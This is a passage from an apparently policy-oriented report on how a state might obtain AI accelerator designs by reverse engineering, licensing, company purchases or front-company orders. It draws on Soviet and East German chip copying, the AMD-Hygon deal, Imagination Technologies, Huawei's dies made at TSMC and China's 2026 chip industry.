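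Camouflage is harder to defeat. Efe and colleagues mislabelled each type of gate in a circuit of only 43 gates, then simulated the possible combinations of functions and discarded those that did not fit, which still left 379. Of the nine they examined closely, the true combination gave the shortest code, but only by a small margin. A buyer could again compare the candidates with a working chip, or expose a few cells of each type and test them electrically. The work is manageable if every cell of a type has the same disguise. Varying the disguise from place to place would require far more work from the buyer, but gates disguised this way take up space and power that makers of accelerators are reluctant to give up. Nvidia has not said publicly that it uses camouflage or locking in the H100.

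### What US law permits

American law allows much of this work. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 protects "mask works", the patterns of a chip's layers, for ten years. Owners lose the protection if they do not register the pattern within two years of first selling the chip. If Nvidia registered the H100's mask work, it is protected until about 2032. But the act lets anyone reproduce a protected pattern to teach, analyse or evaluate the ideas and circuits in it, and use what they learn in their own original layout. Congress wanted to stop companies from photographing a rival's chip and making the same masks, without forbidding the analysis that chip companies routinely did on each other's products.

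Deciding when a new layout is original can be difficult. In *Brooktree v. Advanced Micro Devices*, AMD defended itself with extensive records of its own design work. The jury still found that it had copied Brooktree's memory cell, which repeated across most of the chip, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 1992. A company that printed the H100's layout unchanged would clearly infringe. One that recovered the logic and drew a new layout for another process would have a much better defence under this act, though Nvidia's patents could still stop it from selling the chip. Federal trade-secret law does not prohibit the analysis itself, because it does not treat reverse engineering a lawfully bought product as an improper way to learn a secret.

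Other rules are less clear. Karadağ and colleagues note that the European Union could class even open-source tools for reverse engineering chips as dual-use technology, so that exporting them would require permission. They add that such restrictions often bind only law-abiding researchers.

The law matters more in the years before a breakout than during one, when a state would not worry about Nvidia's mask rights. In those earlier years, it leaves the state free to build up the necessary skills openly. Companies such as TechInsights already take chips apart as a business, so a laboratory with the same kinds of microscopes and staff would look ordinary until its government decided to use it to copy chips.

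## Soviet and East German copies of Western chips

The Soviet Union and East Germany copied Western chips for decades. Their engineers took the chips apart, and their intelligence services supplied documents and smuggled in machines. Both countries made working copies of American processors, usually three to seven years after the originals appeared, but struggled to make them cheaply and in large numbers. Much of the delay came from manufacturing rather than copying, so this history only partly supports the common view that a country that copies is bound to stay behind.

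### How Soviet engineers copied Intel and DEC

In the 1960s a Soviet exchange student, Boris Malin, brought a Texas Instruments integrated circuit home from a year in Pennsylvania. The official in charge of Soviet microelectronics ordered him to copy it exactly. The Soviet industry later used chipmaking tools that measured in inches, which made American chips easier to copy. By 1985 most Soviet integrated circuits were copies of Western ones, according to *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a public paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

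Sample chips were easy to get, but documents and test equipment took more effort. To obtain them, the Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons development, sent shopping lists to the KGB, military intelligence and the trade ministry, and set aside about half a billion rubles a year for purchases. In the mid-1970s, for example, it requested technical documents and operating-system data for IBM's System/370 mainframe computers, and in the early 1980s it requested an American machine that tested memory chips. Soviet agents obtained the tester, and engineers copied its design concepts, which saved several hundred man-years of work. The machine itself could also help them reverse engineer Western chips.

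Reading a chip's circuits was far easier than it would be today. Intel's 8080 processor had at most about 6,000 transistors, and its features were 6 micrometres wide, over 400 times the width of the finest wires in an H100. But the Soviet version, the K580, was not an exact copy. The CIA's then-secret *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) found that Soviet engineers adapted American designs to their own manufacturing processes. A thief who took a TSMC layout to another factory would also have to adapt it, but the Soviet engineers had only a few thousand transistors to redraw.

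The CIA dated the first appearance of several originals and their copies.

| American original | Soviet copy | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 3002 (1974) | K589 (1977) | 3 years |
| Intel 8080A (1973) | K580 (1978) | 5 years |
| AMD 2901 (1975) | K1804 (1981) | 6 years |
| Motorola 10800 (1975) | K1800 (1982) | 7 years |
| Intel 8086 (1977) | K1810 (1983) | 6 years |

Some of the dates are uncertain by about a year. Intel launched the 8080 in April 1974, and the earliest known Soviet computer to use the copy dates from 1979, which also gives a delay of about five years.

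Soviet engineers copied whole computers too. They modelled the SM-3 and SM-4 on small computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), and both could run DEC's programs unchanged. The delay was about four to six years, compared with seven to eight years for mainframes based on IBM's. Another Soviet institute based its SM-1 and SM-2 on a Hewlett-Packard computer but made them incompatible with Hewlett-Packard's software, which lost much of the benefit of copying.

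These delays were probably longer than the copying itself took. Development of the 8086 copy seems to have started only in 1982, when the original had been on sale for about four years. Soviet planners often waited to see which Western product succeeded, and the CIA described their choice of IBM's mainframes as a low-risk decision to adopt a proven system. The planners could also pick products that were easy to copy. The CIA thought that DEC's VAX-11/750, whose processor had four circuit boards, would be easier to copy than the VAX-11/780, which had 23. A state in breakout would not have to wait years before starting, so the delays in the table overstate how long it would take to copy 1970s chips.

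Production was a much bigger problem. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000. In 1979 the SM computers had yield and reliability problems, and officials hoped to make 1,000 a year by 1982. DEC had nearly 100,000 of its minicomputers in use by the end of 1981.

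### How much of the Soviet advance came from theft

The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years in 1985. Because the number of transistors on a leading chip doubled about every two years, leading Western chips would have had roughly 32 to 64 times as many transistors as Soviet chips in the mid-1970s, but only four to eight times as many in 1985. To catch up that much, Soviet industry would have had to cover about 16 years of Western progress in ten.

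The Pentagon credited this advance largely to Western manufacturing equipment. Since the early 1970s, the Soviets had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces, some legally and many illegally. In one year, they illegally obtained 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces for treating wafers and ten machines for aligning masks. They also bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon before the West restricted its sale in 1980.

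This explanation is plausible because Soviet engineers had been able to get sample chips all along. If designs had been the main obstacle, the gap should have closed earlier. But the paper was meant to encourage tighter controls on such equipment, which was a reason to emphasise the machines. It also does not separate the effect of the equipment from the effects of Soviet research and the thousands of documents that arrived each year.

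The CIA reached similar figures for 1984, with the Soviets four to six years behind in microprocessors and three to five years behind in the main type of computer memory. It based these figures on the dates of first deliveries and thought the gap would be at least several years wider if it counted production volume and quality. A classified estimate two years earlier, which survives in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, called the use of Western technology a major factor in Soviet progress in microelectronics and computers. Neither agency calculated how many years the Soviets had gained from copying chip designs alone.

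Both expected the gap to widen. The Pentagon argued that copying newer chips would mean tracking hundreds of thousands of connections, understanding how they fitted together and mastering more complex manufacturing steps. The delays in the table are consistent with this, rising from three and five years in the late 1970s to six or seven in the early 1980s. But the trend is weak, because the CIA identified a Soviet copy of the Intel 8088, a close relative of the 8086, that came only four years after the original.

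Soviet production could fall far short of plans even in a factory bought from abroad, with no copying involved. In the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union bought a complete Japanese factory for Yerevan to make plated-wire memory, an expensive type that resists radiation and keeps its data without power. The supplier provided the machines and enough documentation to build more such factories. The plant was meant to produce 120 million bits a year, or about 15 megabytes. In its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million bits, less than 5 per cent of the planned rate. The CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment.

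The comparison is a little unfair because a new factory rarely reaches full output immediately. But the Soviets had the design, the recipe, the machines and the seller's help, and the materials still held them back. The Japanese company stopped making this kind of memory the same year it handed over the plant.

### The Z80 copy and Toshiba's memory designs

In 1977, a report that East Germany was up to nine years behind in microelectronics alarmed the country's leaders, according to the DDR Museum. They responded with large investments and industrial espionage.

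One of the first results was the U880, an unlicensed copy of the Z80, an eight-bit processor that the American company Zilog introduced in 1976. Production began in Erfurt in 1980. The U880 reproduced the Z80's official instructions, its undocumented ones, and many of its bugs. Engineers working only from Zilog's manual would hardly have reproduced so many of the undocumented instructions and bugs, so the East German engineers almost certainly copied the circuit itself. Production continued until about 1996, several years after East Germany ceased to exist.

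Copies of later processors took longer. East Germany's version of Intel's 80286 appeared in 1989, seven years after the original. Engineers worked on copying DEC's MicroVAX processor from 1986 to 1990. Zatlin (2008) writes in *Out of Sight* that East Germany began mass-producing 16-bit processors about seven and a half years after their introduction in the United States. West Germany, which faced no embargo, was three years behind the Americans, so East Germany trailed its Western neighbour by less than five years.

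Zatlin writes mainly about Gerhardt Ronneberger, an electronics salesman who bought embargoed technology for the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. In 1985 Ronneberger persuaded Toshiba to supply, for 25 million West German marks, equipment and know-how for making 256-kilobit memory chips. Toshiba also provided the chip designs and good customer service. Two years later, after the CIA had exposed another illegal Toshiba sale, the company offered to return 95 per cent of the money if East Germany destroyed all evidence of the deal. East Germany kept the original templates, and Ronneberger broke copies he had made for the occasion and dissolved them in acid while Toshiba's representatives watched.

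If Toshiba repaid the money as promised, East Germany got the designs and know-how for about 1.25 million West German marks. This was an extraordinary success for the Stasi, but the factories were much less successful. Engineers struggled to create rooms clean enough for chip production, and shortages elsewhere in the planned economy disrupted the work. Each 256-kilobit chip cost more than 566 East German marks to make, not counting hidden subsidies. That was at least ten times the price of a comparable Western chip, which sold for the equivalent of 18 to 54 marks. The government sold the East German chip to domestic manufacturers for 17 marks to persuade them to use it.

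The whole microelectronics programme cost 14 billion marks. Zatlin gives this sum in West German marks, which would be about 50 billion East German marks at the exchange rate implied by his chip prices, but the original figure may have been in East German marks. In either currency, building an industry around stolen designs cost far more than obtaining them.

In 1985, Ronneberger also negotiated to buy about 50,000 simpler memory chips from a South Korean company, which agreed to mark them with the name of an East German manufacturer. A colleague admitted during the talks that the main purpose was to save face before the Politburo. Some of East Germany's apparent progress in chip production may therefore have been imported chips labeled as East German.

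### The one-megabit chip

In 1986 the East German government ordered a research centre in Dresden to develop a one-megabit memory chip, which could hold about a million bits. The company Carl Zeiss Jena helped, and on 12 September 1988 it presented the result to Erich Honecker, the country's leader. According to the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, some employees had swapped the original chip for a similar one shortly before the ceremony, and one of them still has the original.

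The engineers went from order to demonstration in two years, which is fast, even if the chip Honecker received was not the right one. Toshiba's 256-kilobit designs were an obvious place to start, and the engineers had been working with Japanese equipment. It is uncertain how much they copied for the new chip. The chip went through at least two revisions before it was ready for production, so having a working sample did not mean that production could begin.

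The Dresden centre produced the chip only in small quantities. The DDR Museum's *GDR 1 megabit memory chip* estimates that each one would have cost 100 times as much as its Western counterpart, which Toshiba had been mass-producing for two years. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that by July 1989 IBM was making four-megabit chips at a plant in West Germany.

Judged by the date of its first sample, East Germany was only two years behind Toshiba, its best result in any of these projects. It was much further behind in production and had still not caught up when the state collapsed the following year. This is a good reason to distrust estimates of a country's progress based on its first working chip, including any based on the pilot wafers that Chengdu Gaozhen produced in 2022.

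### What the Stasi's files did for productivity

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the Stasi's records to test whether espionage benefited the East German economy overall, a question that individual chips do little to answer. The records list 189,725 pieces of information received between 1970 and 1989, with the date of each and the code name of its source, according to the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage*.

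Glitz and Meyersson matched the information to branches of industry and compared it with changes in total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital produces. They found that the productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more in the industries that received more information, as expected if espionage helped. Without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity at the end of the Cold War would have been 13.3 per cent lower.

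Espionage helped East Germany a good deal, but most of its productivity gap with West Germany remained. The think tank ITIF (2020), summarising an earlier version of the study, reports that West Germany was then 3.6 times as productive. Taking 13.3 per cent off East German productivity would have raised that ratio to about 4.2.

A weakness of the method is that the Stasi may have targeted technology for industries that the government was already favouring with money and staff, and which might have improved without the stolen technology. Glitz and Meyersson reported in a 2016 draft that the result held in many versions of their analysis, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

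A few high-quality pieces of information accounted for most of the benefit, and the gains were larger in industries already close to the West German level. The second finding suggests that microelectronics, where East Germany was far behind, should have gained relatively little. But ITIF reports that in the earlier version espionage raised productivity by 41 per cent in electronics, compared with about 10 per cent in the economy as a whole. These results may be compatible, since the electronics industry also makes radios, cables and switches, which a factory can improve without being able to make an advanced chip.

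The study also found that espionage crowded out East Germany's own research, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), which covered the draft. Managers may have seen no point in paying for research that the Stasi could deliver for free. This loss of research could weaken a country over twenty years, but would matter much less in a breakout lasting two or three.

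An average across industries cannot show how much time a stolen file would save on one chip. A factory that makes a processor at 100 times the Western price lowers the productivity figures, even though it may have given the government exactly the chip it wanted. And hundreds of small improvements to chemical plants could raise productivity a great deal without bringing anyone closer to a processor. The finding about a few high-quality pieces is more useful here, because it suggests that one complete set of design files could be worth more than thousands of ordinary documents.

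### Whether copying locks in a lag

The simplest argument that copying guarantees a lag is that a copier who needs a finished chip can't start until the original is on sale, and by the time the copy is ready, the original's maker has moved on to a newer one. Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* presents the rapid doubling of transistor counts as a main reason the Soviet Union could not catch up.

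This argument shows that a country cannot overtake others by copying alone, but not that the lag must be long or must grow. A copier with stolen files for an unreleased product could start before the original went on sale, and one with a good factory could finish in a year or two. A country can also become competent by copying and then start designing its own chips. CXMT has since become a large and profitable memory maker, though it is still behind the leaders.

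A stronger version of the argument is that engineers who spend their careers reconstructing other people's design decisions may never learn to make their own, and that managers stop paying for original research. The crowding-out in East Germany supports this, as does the Pentagon's observation that the Soviets depended on the West mainly for new ideas, since they could already match existing Western technology in most military fields.

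Copying was probably not the main cause of the lag, because Soviet computers of more original design did no better than the copies. The CIA expected the first Soviet supercomputer in 1985 at the earliest, nine years after the first commercial one in the United States. The most likely candidate was the Elbrus-2, whose project borrowed some ideas from an American computer but went well beyond it. In minicomputers, which the Soviets copied more directly, they were only four to six years behind. The comparison is rough because a supercomputer needs the best chips available and suffers more from a weak industry. Disk drives also weaken the comparison, since the Soviets were still about ten years behind even though the KGB had obtained Western models.

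The CIA blamed the lag on an economy that could not respond quickly to manufacturing problems, secrecy that kept engineers from learning about each other's work, and managers who cared more about quotas than quality, with hardly any mention of copying. Design institutes and factories coordinated so poorly that engineers sometimes had to redesign products to suit what a factory could make. Soviet factories also made too few chips to learn as quickly as American manufacturers, who said that making chips in very large numbers had helped them discover which steps caused most of the rejects.

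Western governments added to these problems through COCOM, the committee that coordinated their restrictions on exports to communist countries. According to Zatlin, Ronneberger paid 30 to 80 per cent above the normal price for embargoed goods and could lose a supplier suddenly, as he did with Toshiba. Freethink reports that the CIA made sure many of the American chips reaching Soviet engineers were faulty. The historian Chris Miller told the magazine that the American industry also had the advantage of a vast civilian market, which the Soviet industry lacked.

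Copying probably made the Soviet Union and East Germany more dependent on others in the long run, but the evidence that it caused most of their lag is weak. Both had poor materials, small markets and limited access to machines, so they would have struggled with original designs too. A state with a modern factory and good engineers might have a much shorter lag.

### Old chips in new weapons

For military purposes, an old chip can be good enough. Soviet engineers directly copied a family of simple logic chips from Texas Instruments, and the military used the copies in strategic and tactical weapons from the mid-1970s. The US Office of the Secretary of Defense considered them an important improvement in quality. The CIA believed that the Soviets had enough computers for high-priority military projects that needed only small numbers. Computer shortages mainly affected other users.

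A missile's guidance computer has to be small, reliable and fast enough for one job. If a five-year-old processor meets these requirements, a newer one adds little. The Soviets also tended to design weapons that needed less computing than American ones.

The strategy worked less well as weapons came to depend on computing. In an article for the Hoover Institution, Miller writes that by the 1980s the Soviet leadership believed it had already lost the arms race because it could not produce the computing power for precision weapons. Soviet chips had improved, but American weapons used much better ones.

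Stolen technology also did not necessarily bring weapons into service sooner. The Office of the Secretary of Defense credited documents about the American F-18 fighter with saving the Soviets some five years in developing aircraft radars, but found that the total time to field advanced weapons had stayed about the same. Soviet designers seem to have used much of the saved time to build more ambitious weapons. A state in breakout could instead settle for an older design and start production earlier.

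Unlike with guidance computers, a government can make up for slow AI accelerators by using more of them, although this takes more electricity and makes networking harder. If each copied chip were a quarter as fast as the best available, the government would need at least four times as many. Soviet factories could supply a few missiles with old chips, but they would have been badly suited to this strategy because they were furthest behind in large-scale production.

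## Licences, company purchases and orders through front companies

Toshiba's sale of memory designs to East Germany broke an embargo, but a state can also obtain foreign designs legally, by licensing them or by buying the company that owns them. AMD licensed a server processor to a Chinese joint venture in 2016 and says the US government had no objection. A Chinese state investor financed the purchase of Imagination Technologies, a British designer of graphics processors. Imagination's licences to Chinese chip companies appear to have been lawful, but it is disputed how much of its engineers' knowledge went with them. Huawei allegedly used another Chinese company, Sophgo, as a front to order chips that American rules stopped TSMC from making for Huawei. Sophgo denies this.

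### AMD's licence and Hygon's processors

Intel and AMD processors share an instruction set called x86, and most server software runs on it. In 2016, AMD agreed to license its x86 and system-on-chip technology for $293 million plus royalties in a deal with THATIC. *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV* (Tom's Hardware, 2019) describes THATIC as a web of public and private Chinese companies that includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences. AMD held 30 per cent of Hygon, the company that would design the chips, and the partners could sell them only in China.

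Hygon was producing its Dhyana processors by July 2018, two years after the deal, according to Burt (2018), *Chinese Company Building x86 Chips Under Joint Venture With AMD*. The processors were reportedly almost the same as AMD's EPYC server chips. The only differences that TechSpot's *No Zen 2 for you* mentions are the identification numbers. Tests described in DV Hardware's *Chinese Hygon Dhyana x86 processors get tested (AMD Zen based)* found a few more. Hygon had replaced the encryption circuits with ones for Chinese standards, and the chip generated random numbers more slowly and less well than AMD's.

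Exactly what AMD handed over is disputed. Tom's Hardware wrote that the joint venture had access to the RTL of Zen, the processor core inside EPYC, but added a note to the passage after AMD contacted the publication. In the same article, it described the finer details of the transfer as unknown.

The finished chips do not settle the question. Encryption circuits are fairly separate from the rest of a processor, so Hygon could have replaced them without knowing how a Zen core works. The close similarity between Hygon's chips and AMD's also suggests that Hygon kept most of AMD's layout, which would have required the same manufacturing process. A company could make such a chip from a layout and some interface documents, but it would need the RTL and its tests to develop a successor.

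The adaptation probably took less than two years. AMD did not release the first EPYC chips until 2017, so Hygon spent part of that time waiting for the original, and Dhyana followed EPYC by only about a year. This was much faster than the Soviet copies of Intel's chips, but Hygon had the owner's cooperation and a factory willing to make the chip, neither of which a thief would have.

AMD has defended the deal as legal. In a statement carried by MacSurfer, the company said that no agency had objected and that the US Commerce Department had told it beforehand that the technology was not restricted. It also said faster processors were already on sale.

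The licence covered a single core design, and in 2019 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, ruled out extending it to the next one, Zen 2. In June of that year the Commerce Department put Hygon on its Entity List. Hygon stayed in business, although DV Hardware had called the project essentially dead. It listed its shares in Shanghai in 2022 and has continued to sell x86 server processors, which it says it developed itself.

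It is uncertain how far these later chips depart from Zen. Hygon could have added more copies of the licensed core and redrawn the chip for a finer process, which would show skill in physical design. Designing a new core would be much stronger evidence that it had learned AMD's architecture.

AI accelerators usually need a separate server processor to feed them data and run the operating system, so the licence gave China a domestic source for another part of an AI data centre. Hygon now also sells AI accelerators, but the reported terms of the 2016 licence don't show where those designs came from.

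### Imagination under Chinese-backed ownership

Imagination designs graphics processors as IP blocks and makes no chips itself. Customers such as Apple build the blocks into their own chips. The private equity firm Canyon Bridge bought the company in 2017. Imagination's former chief executive, Ron Black, told British MPs in May 2026 that Canyon Bridge had practically one investor, the Chinese state-owned enterprise China Reform, and made one investment, Imagination (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Canyon Bridge had earlier tried to buy the American company Lattice Semiconductor, but the US committee that screens foreign investment blocked the purchase.

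Buying a chip design company gives the buyer more than a licence would. The buyer acquires the RTL of every product, the tests, the records of failed ideas, and the engineers for as long as they stay. It could also move all of this to another country, subject to export controls.

Black says China Reform asked for something like this. He told the MPs that it invited him to a teahouse in Beijing late on a Sunday and asked him to work for it directly. He said his job would have been to hand over the technology, have Chinese engineers learn what Imagination's British staff knew, and then dismiss the British staff. Black says he refused. He also says that China Reform would stop paying Canyon Bridge's management fees when it wanted something changed.

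Imagination dismissed Black in April 2020. An employment tribunal later found that the main reason was his whistleblowing, which Law360's *Tech Biz Unfairly Fired CEO For Whistleblowing On China Deal* describes as warnings about the risks of moving the headquarters to China in return for investment. The tribunal's reasons on compensation, Employment Tribunals' *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited and Others* (2026), also found that the chairman, Ray Bingham, had been willing to keep Black but joined the other directors in dismissing him, partly because of pressure from China Reform. This suggests that China Reform was not a passive investor.

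The tribunal reduced most of the compensation by a fifth because Black's conduct had contributed to his dismissal. It also thought he would have left within six months anyway. The remedy judgment, *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited* (Employment Tribunals, 2026), awarded him $1,997,257. Jon Peddie Research reports that Black had sought about £200 million and that the dispute is now closed.

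The reasons on compensation contain no finding that designs or knowledge went to China. British law protects whistleblowers who reasonably believe what they disclose, even if they are mistaken, so Black's victory doesn't prove that a transfer took place.

Most of the claims about actual transfers come from the research group UK-China Transparency. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU designers received key technologies from British company Imagination Technology*, the group accuses Imagination's managers and Canyon Bridge of helping to move key technology to Moore Threads, Biren and Innosilicon, Chinese companies that now compete with Imagination. At least two of them, Innosilicon and Moore Threads, were ordinary customers. Byrne's *Imagination's GPU Adds DirectX 11* reports that they chose Imagination's BXT, a graphics design for PCs and cloud-gaming servers.

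The main dispute is about the training that came with the licences. Computing's *UK chip designer denies accusations of AI technology transfers to China* reports that, according to two whistleblowers, the "knowledge transfer programmes" were so broad that specialists from Moore Threads and Biren could almost certainly reproduce Imagination's entire technology. Imagination denied deliberately transferring its key technology and said that neither it nor its owners had ever considered or made a deal meant to let China use its technology for state or military purposes. Firstpost reports that the company says it has ended its licences with the Chinese firms that the United States blacklisted.

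The first part of the reply concerns Imagination's aims, so it could be true even if the training was extensive. Some training is normal with such licences, because customers need to know how to connect the block to the rest of their chip and write software for it. They don't usually need to know why the designers arranged the arithmetic units as they did, or which alternatives failed. The whistleblowers' claim implies that the training covered this kind of knowledge, and Imagination's denial of a deliberate transfer seems to contradict it. The customers' engineers would keep what they had learned even if the licences ended.

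Imagination's graphics designs would be a useful but incomplete starting point for an AI accelerator. Graphics chips and AI accelerators both run many calculations in parallel and need a compiler to divide up the work. But the designers of a cloud gaming chip, like those of AMD's leaked gaming chips, would have little reason to include large matrix units or an interface to HBM.

Britain has screened foreign investments more closely since 2021. Aline Doussin, a trade lawyer who appeared before the same committee, said the government had received more than 1,000 notifications in the previous year. She estimated that it attached conditions to 4 or 5 per cent of the deals it cleared, compared with almost half in France. Black thought the new rules were good but doubted that anyone would enforce them.

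### Sophgo's orders at TSMC

TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend 910 accelerator. TSMC now needs an American licence to make chips for Huawei, because its factories use American technology. According to TechSpot, which cites Reuters, Huawei responded by giving its designs to Sophgo, which passed them on to TSMC. Sophgo is a chip designer allied with Bitmain, a supplier of cryptocurrency-mining machines, and TSMC accepted its orders at the time.

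The arrangement became known in 2024, when TechInsights examined Huawei's Ascend 910B and found that TSMC had made the processor die. Earlier reports had named SMIC as the manufacturer. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC states that in October of that year it told the American and Taiwanese authorities that a restricted company might have received a customer's chip.

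Sophgo says it gave TSMC evidence that it was not involved, according to heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. Verdict reports that the United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025. The account of how the designs reached the manufacturer comes from unnamed sources, so it is less certain than the manufacturer's identity. In October 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* reported that TechInsights had also found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C. TSMC had cut off Sophgo a year earlier, so Huawei had evidently built up a stock.

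Estimates of the number of dies range from two to three million. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reports that government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million and that Huawei now had them all. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND put the figure at nearly three million in the South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*. Crypto News Navigator attributes to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis an estimate of 2.9 million dies and a price of about $500 million for the wafers.

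That website is a weak source, but the price fits the other reports. American law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the forbidden transactions, and Reuters' sources spoke of a possible penalty of $1 billion or more, which would require transactions worth at least $500 million. At $500 million, each die would have cost Huawei about $170, before memory and packaging.

An Ascend 910C contains two of these dies, so if Huawei had 2.9 million dies and lost none in packaging, it could have built nearly 1.5 million accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in* estimates that the dies were enough for around a million, or about a year of Huawei's needs.

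In October 2024, Patel and colleagues thought that Huawei had obtained only thousands of wafers this way, compared with the tens of thousands that SMIC had run for Huawei's accelerators. The later estimates make the TSMC supply look much more important. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) puts Chinese production at thirty good dies per wafer. At that rate, SMIC would have needed about 97,000 wafers to produce 2.9 million dies. Sophgo's orders may therefore have given Huawei at least as many usable dies as SMIC had by then.

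The $1 billion was only a possible penalty. The Commerce Department had taken no official action against TSMC when the figure became public in April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. The department normally begins by sending a company a letter listing the violations and proposed charges, and the company has 30 days to answer. Actual fines can be far below the maximum. In 2023, the disk-drive maker Seagate had to pay $300 million for sending Huawei $1.1 billion worth of drives.

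### How a factory could recognise the real customer

TSMC argued that its place in the supply chain limits what it can know about the final users of its chips (Bloomberg Law, *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips*, 2025). This is true of what happens after delivery, but a factory has the complete layout of every chip it makes. The chip Sophgo ordered closely resembled the Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei. TSMC could in principle have used software to compare the two layouts and find the similarity before production began.

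Such a check would work even better against a stolen layout. If a front company sent TSMC the files of an Nvidia accelerator, TSMC would already have the originals to compare them with. A state that wanted to use an unsuspecting factory would therefore be safer with a new design by its own engineers than with a famous competitor's.

Governments have since tightened the rules on such orders. In June 2026, two US senators asked for a ban on making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (Taipei Times, 2026). In November, a new American rule stopped factories from relying on a customer's specifications to judge how powerful a chip is. Designers must now prove that their chips comply, and TSMC has reportedly paused some shipments, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales,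 2026). Even 16- and 14-nanometre chips, a generation about ten years old, are affected. Taiwan is also investigating 166 cases in a crackdown on technology companies that hide Chinese ownership, according to *Taiwan is cracking down on tech companies hiding their illegal Chinese ownership* (Hale, 2026).

These measures would make it harder to stockpile chips before a breakout. Once a state openly withdrew from an agreement, foreign factories would presumably refuse all its orders, so it would have to rely on its stockpile and its own plants.

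### Why Huawei needed TSMC more than a design

If the reports are right, Huawei took a considerable legal risk by giving one of its most valuable designs to another company and then to a foreign factory. It would hardly have done this if it had mainly lacked good designs. SMIC could already make a version of the chip on its 7-nanometre-class process, but it could not supply Huawei with enough good dies at a reasonable cost.

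For China in those years, manufacturing capacity was therefore scarcer than accelerator designs. This may not be true elsewhere. A country without a chip designer like Huawei would have to find both a design and a factory, and a front company could obtain the design only if someone sold it one.

The affair also suggests why the two shortages are so different in practice. Huawei could send its design to Sophgo as files, and Sophgo could send them to TSMC, but nobody could send SMIC the machines and experience behind TSMC's yield in the same way.

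### China's accelerator designs in 2026

China now has many accelerator designers. American Affairs counts Huawei, Cambricon, Enflame, Sophgo and Biren among the country's leading AI hardware companies. Huawei, whose accelerators are the best known, announced in September 2025 that it would release a new Ascend generation about once a year, starting with the 950 in 2026. *China GPU race, Part 2* (Li, 2026) describes Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Enflame as taking four different approaches to competing with Nvidia.

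Investors have put a lot of money into these companies. Moore Threads and MetaX went public in late 2025 and Biren in early 2026, and Enflame planned to raise $893 million. Li sees signs of financial strain, so some of the companies may not survive, but a government could still use their designs and engineers.

These companies all have trouble getting their chips made. American Affairs reports that the Entity List prevents Biren, MetaX, Enflame, Moore Threads and Sophgo from using TSMC. They depend on SMIC, which agreed to give them a limited share of its advanced capacity in late 2025 and was expected to give them more in 2026. SMIC also has to make Huawei's accelerators and phone processors, and its yields on advanced chips are often low and inconsistent.

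SMIC seems to have enough Dutch lithography machines to make about 70,000 advanced wafers a month. With other Chinese factories, the total could approach 100,000 a month by the end of 2026. American Affairs puts the upper limit at three million AI chips a year, based on 100,000 wafers with thirty good dies each. But 100,000 wafers is about one month of the expected capacity, so this limit applies only if AI chips get around a twelfth of a year's output. If they got half, the same yield would give about 18 million dies a year. American Affairs accepts that the number could be much higher if SMIC used all its advanced tools for AI processors.

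Memory could then limit AI chip production, because extra processor dies are of limited use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go beside them. American Affairs forecasts that CXMT's HBM output in 2026 will be mainly older generations, with a small amount of the newer HBM3.

It is also unclear how much of China's most advanced production is domestic. In December 2025, the trade publication TechPowerUp reported that SMIC had begun volume production on a 5-nanometre-class process. According to rumours in China, TSMC had made the chips, and intermediaries were still placing orders with it. By early 2026, American Affairs had found no clear teardown evidence that SMIC had made a 5-nanometre-class chip at commercial scale. The rumours are weak evidence, but the Sophgo affair makes them more plausible. It may also become harder to find out who made the chips, because China's commerce ministry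 has put TechInsights on its list of unreliable entities for reporting on Huawei chips made at TSMC.

China would gain less from a stolen accelerator design than a state with no chip designers would, because it could start a breakout with a chip it already makes. Huawei's engineers know their own RTL, have the tests and software for it, and have already adapted a design to SMIC's process, advantages they would not have with an Nvidia layout.

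But the shortage of factory capacity also makes a better design more valuable. If SMIC can make only a fixed number of wafers, a design that gets 30 per cent more computing from each one has the same effect as 30 per cent more factory capacity. China could therefore still benefit from stolen RTL or test results for particular blocks, such as a matrix unit. Its engineers could adapt these for their next chip without delaying production of the current one.

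The Chinese government seems to want its companies to rely less on copying. In August 2026, it introduced penalties for copied chip designs and guidelines that require originality and independent development, according to *China cracks down on copycat chip designs with new regulations and penalties* (Shilov, 2026). The rules still allow Chinese companies to have their chips made by TSMC or Samsung.

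## How much time a stolen design would save

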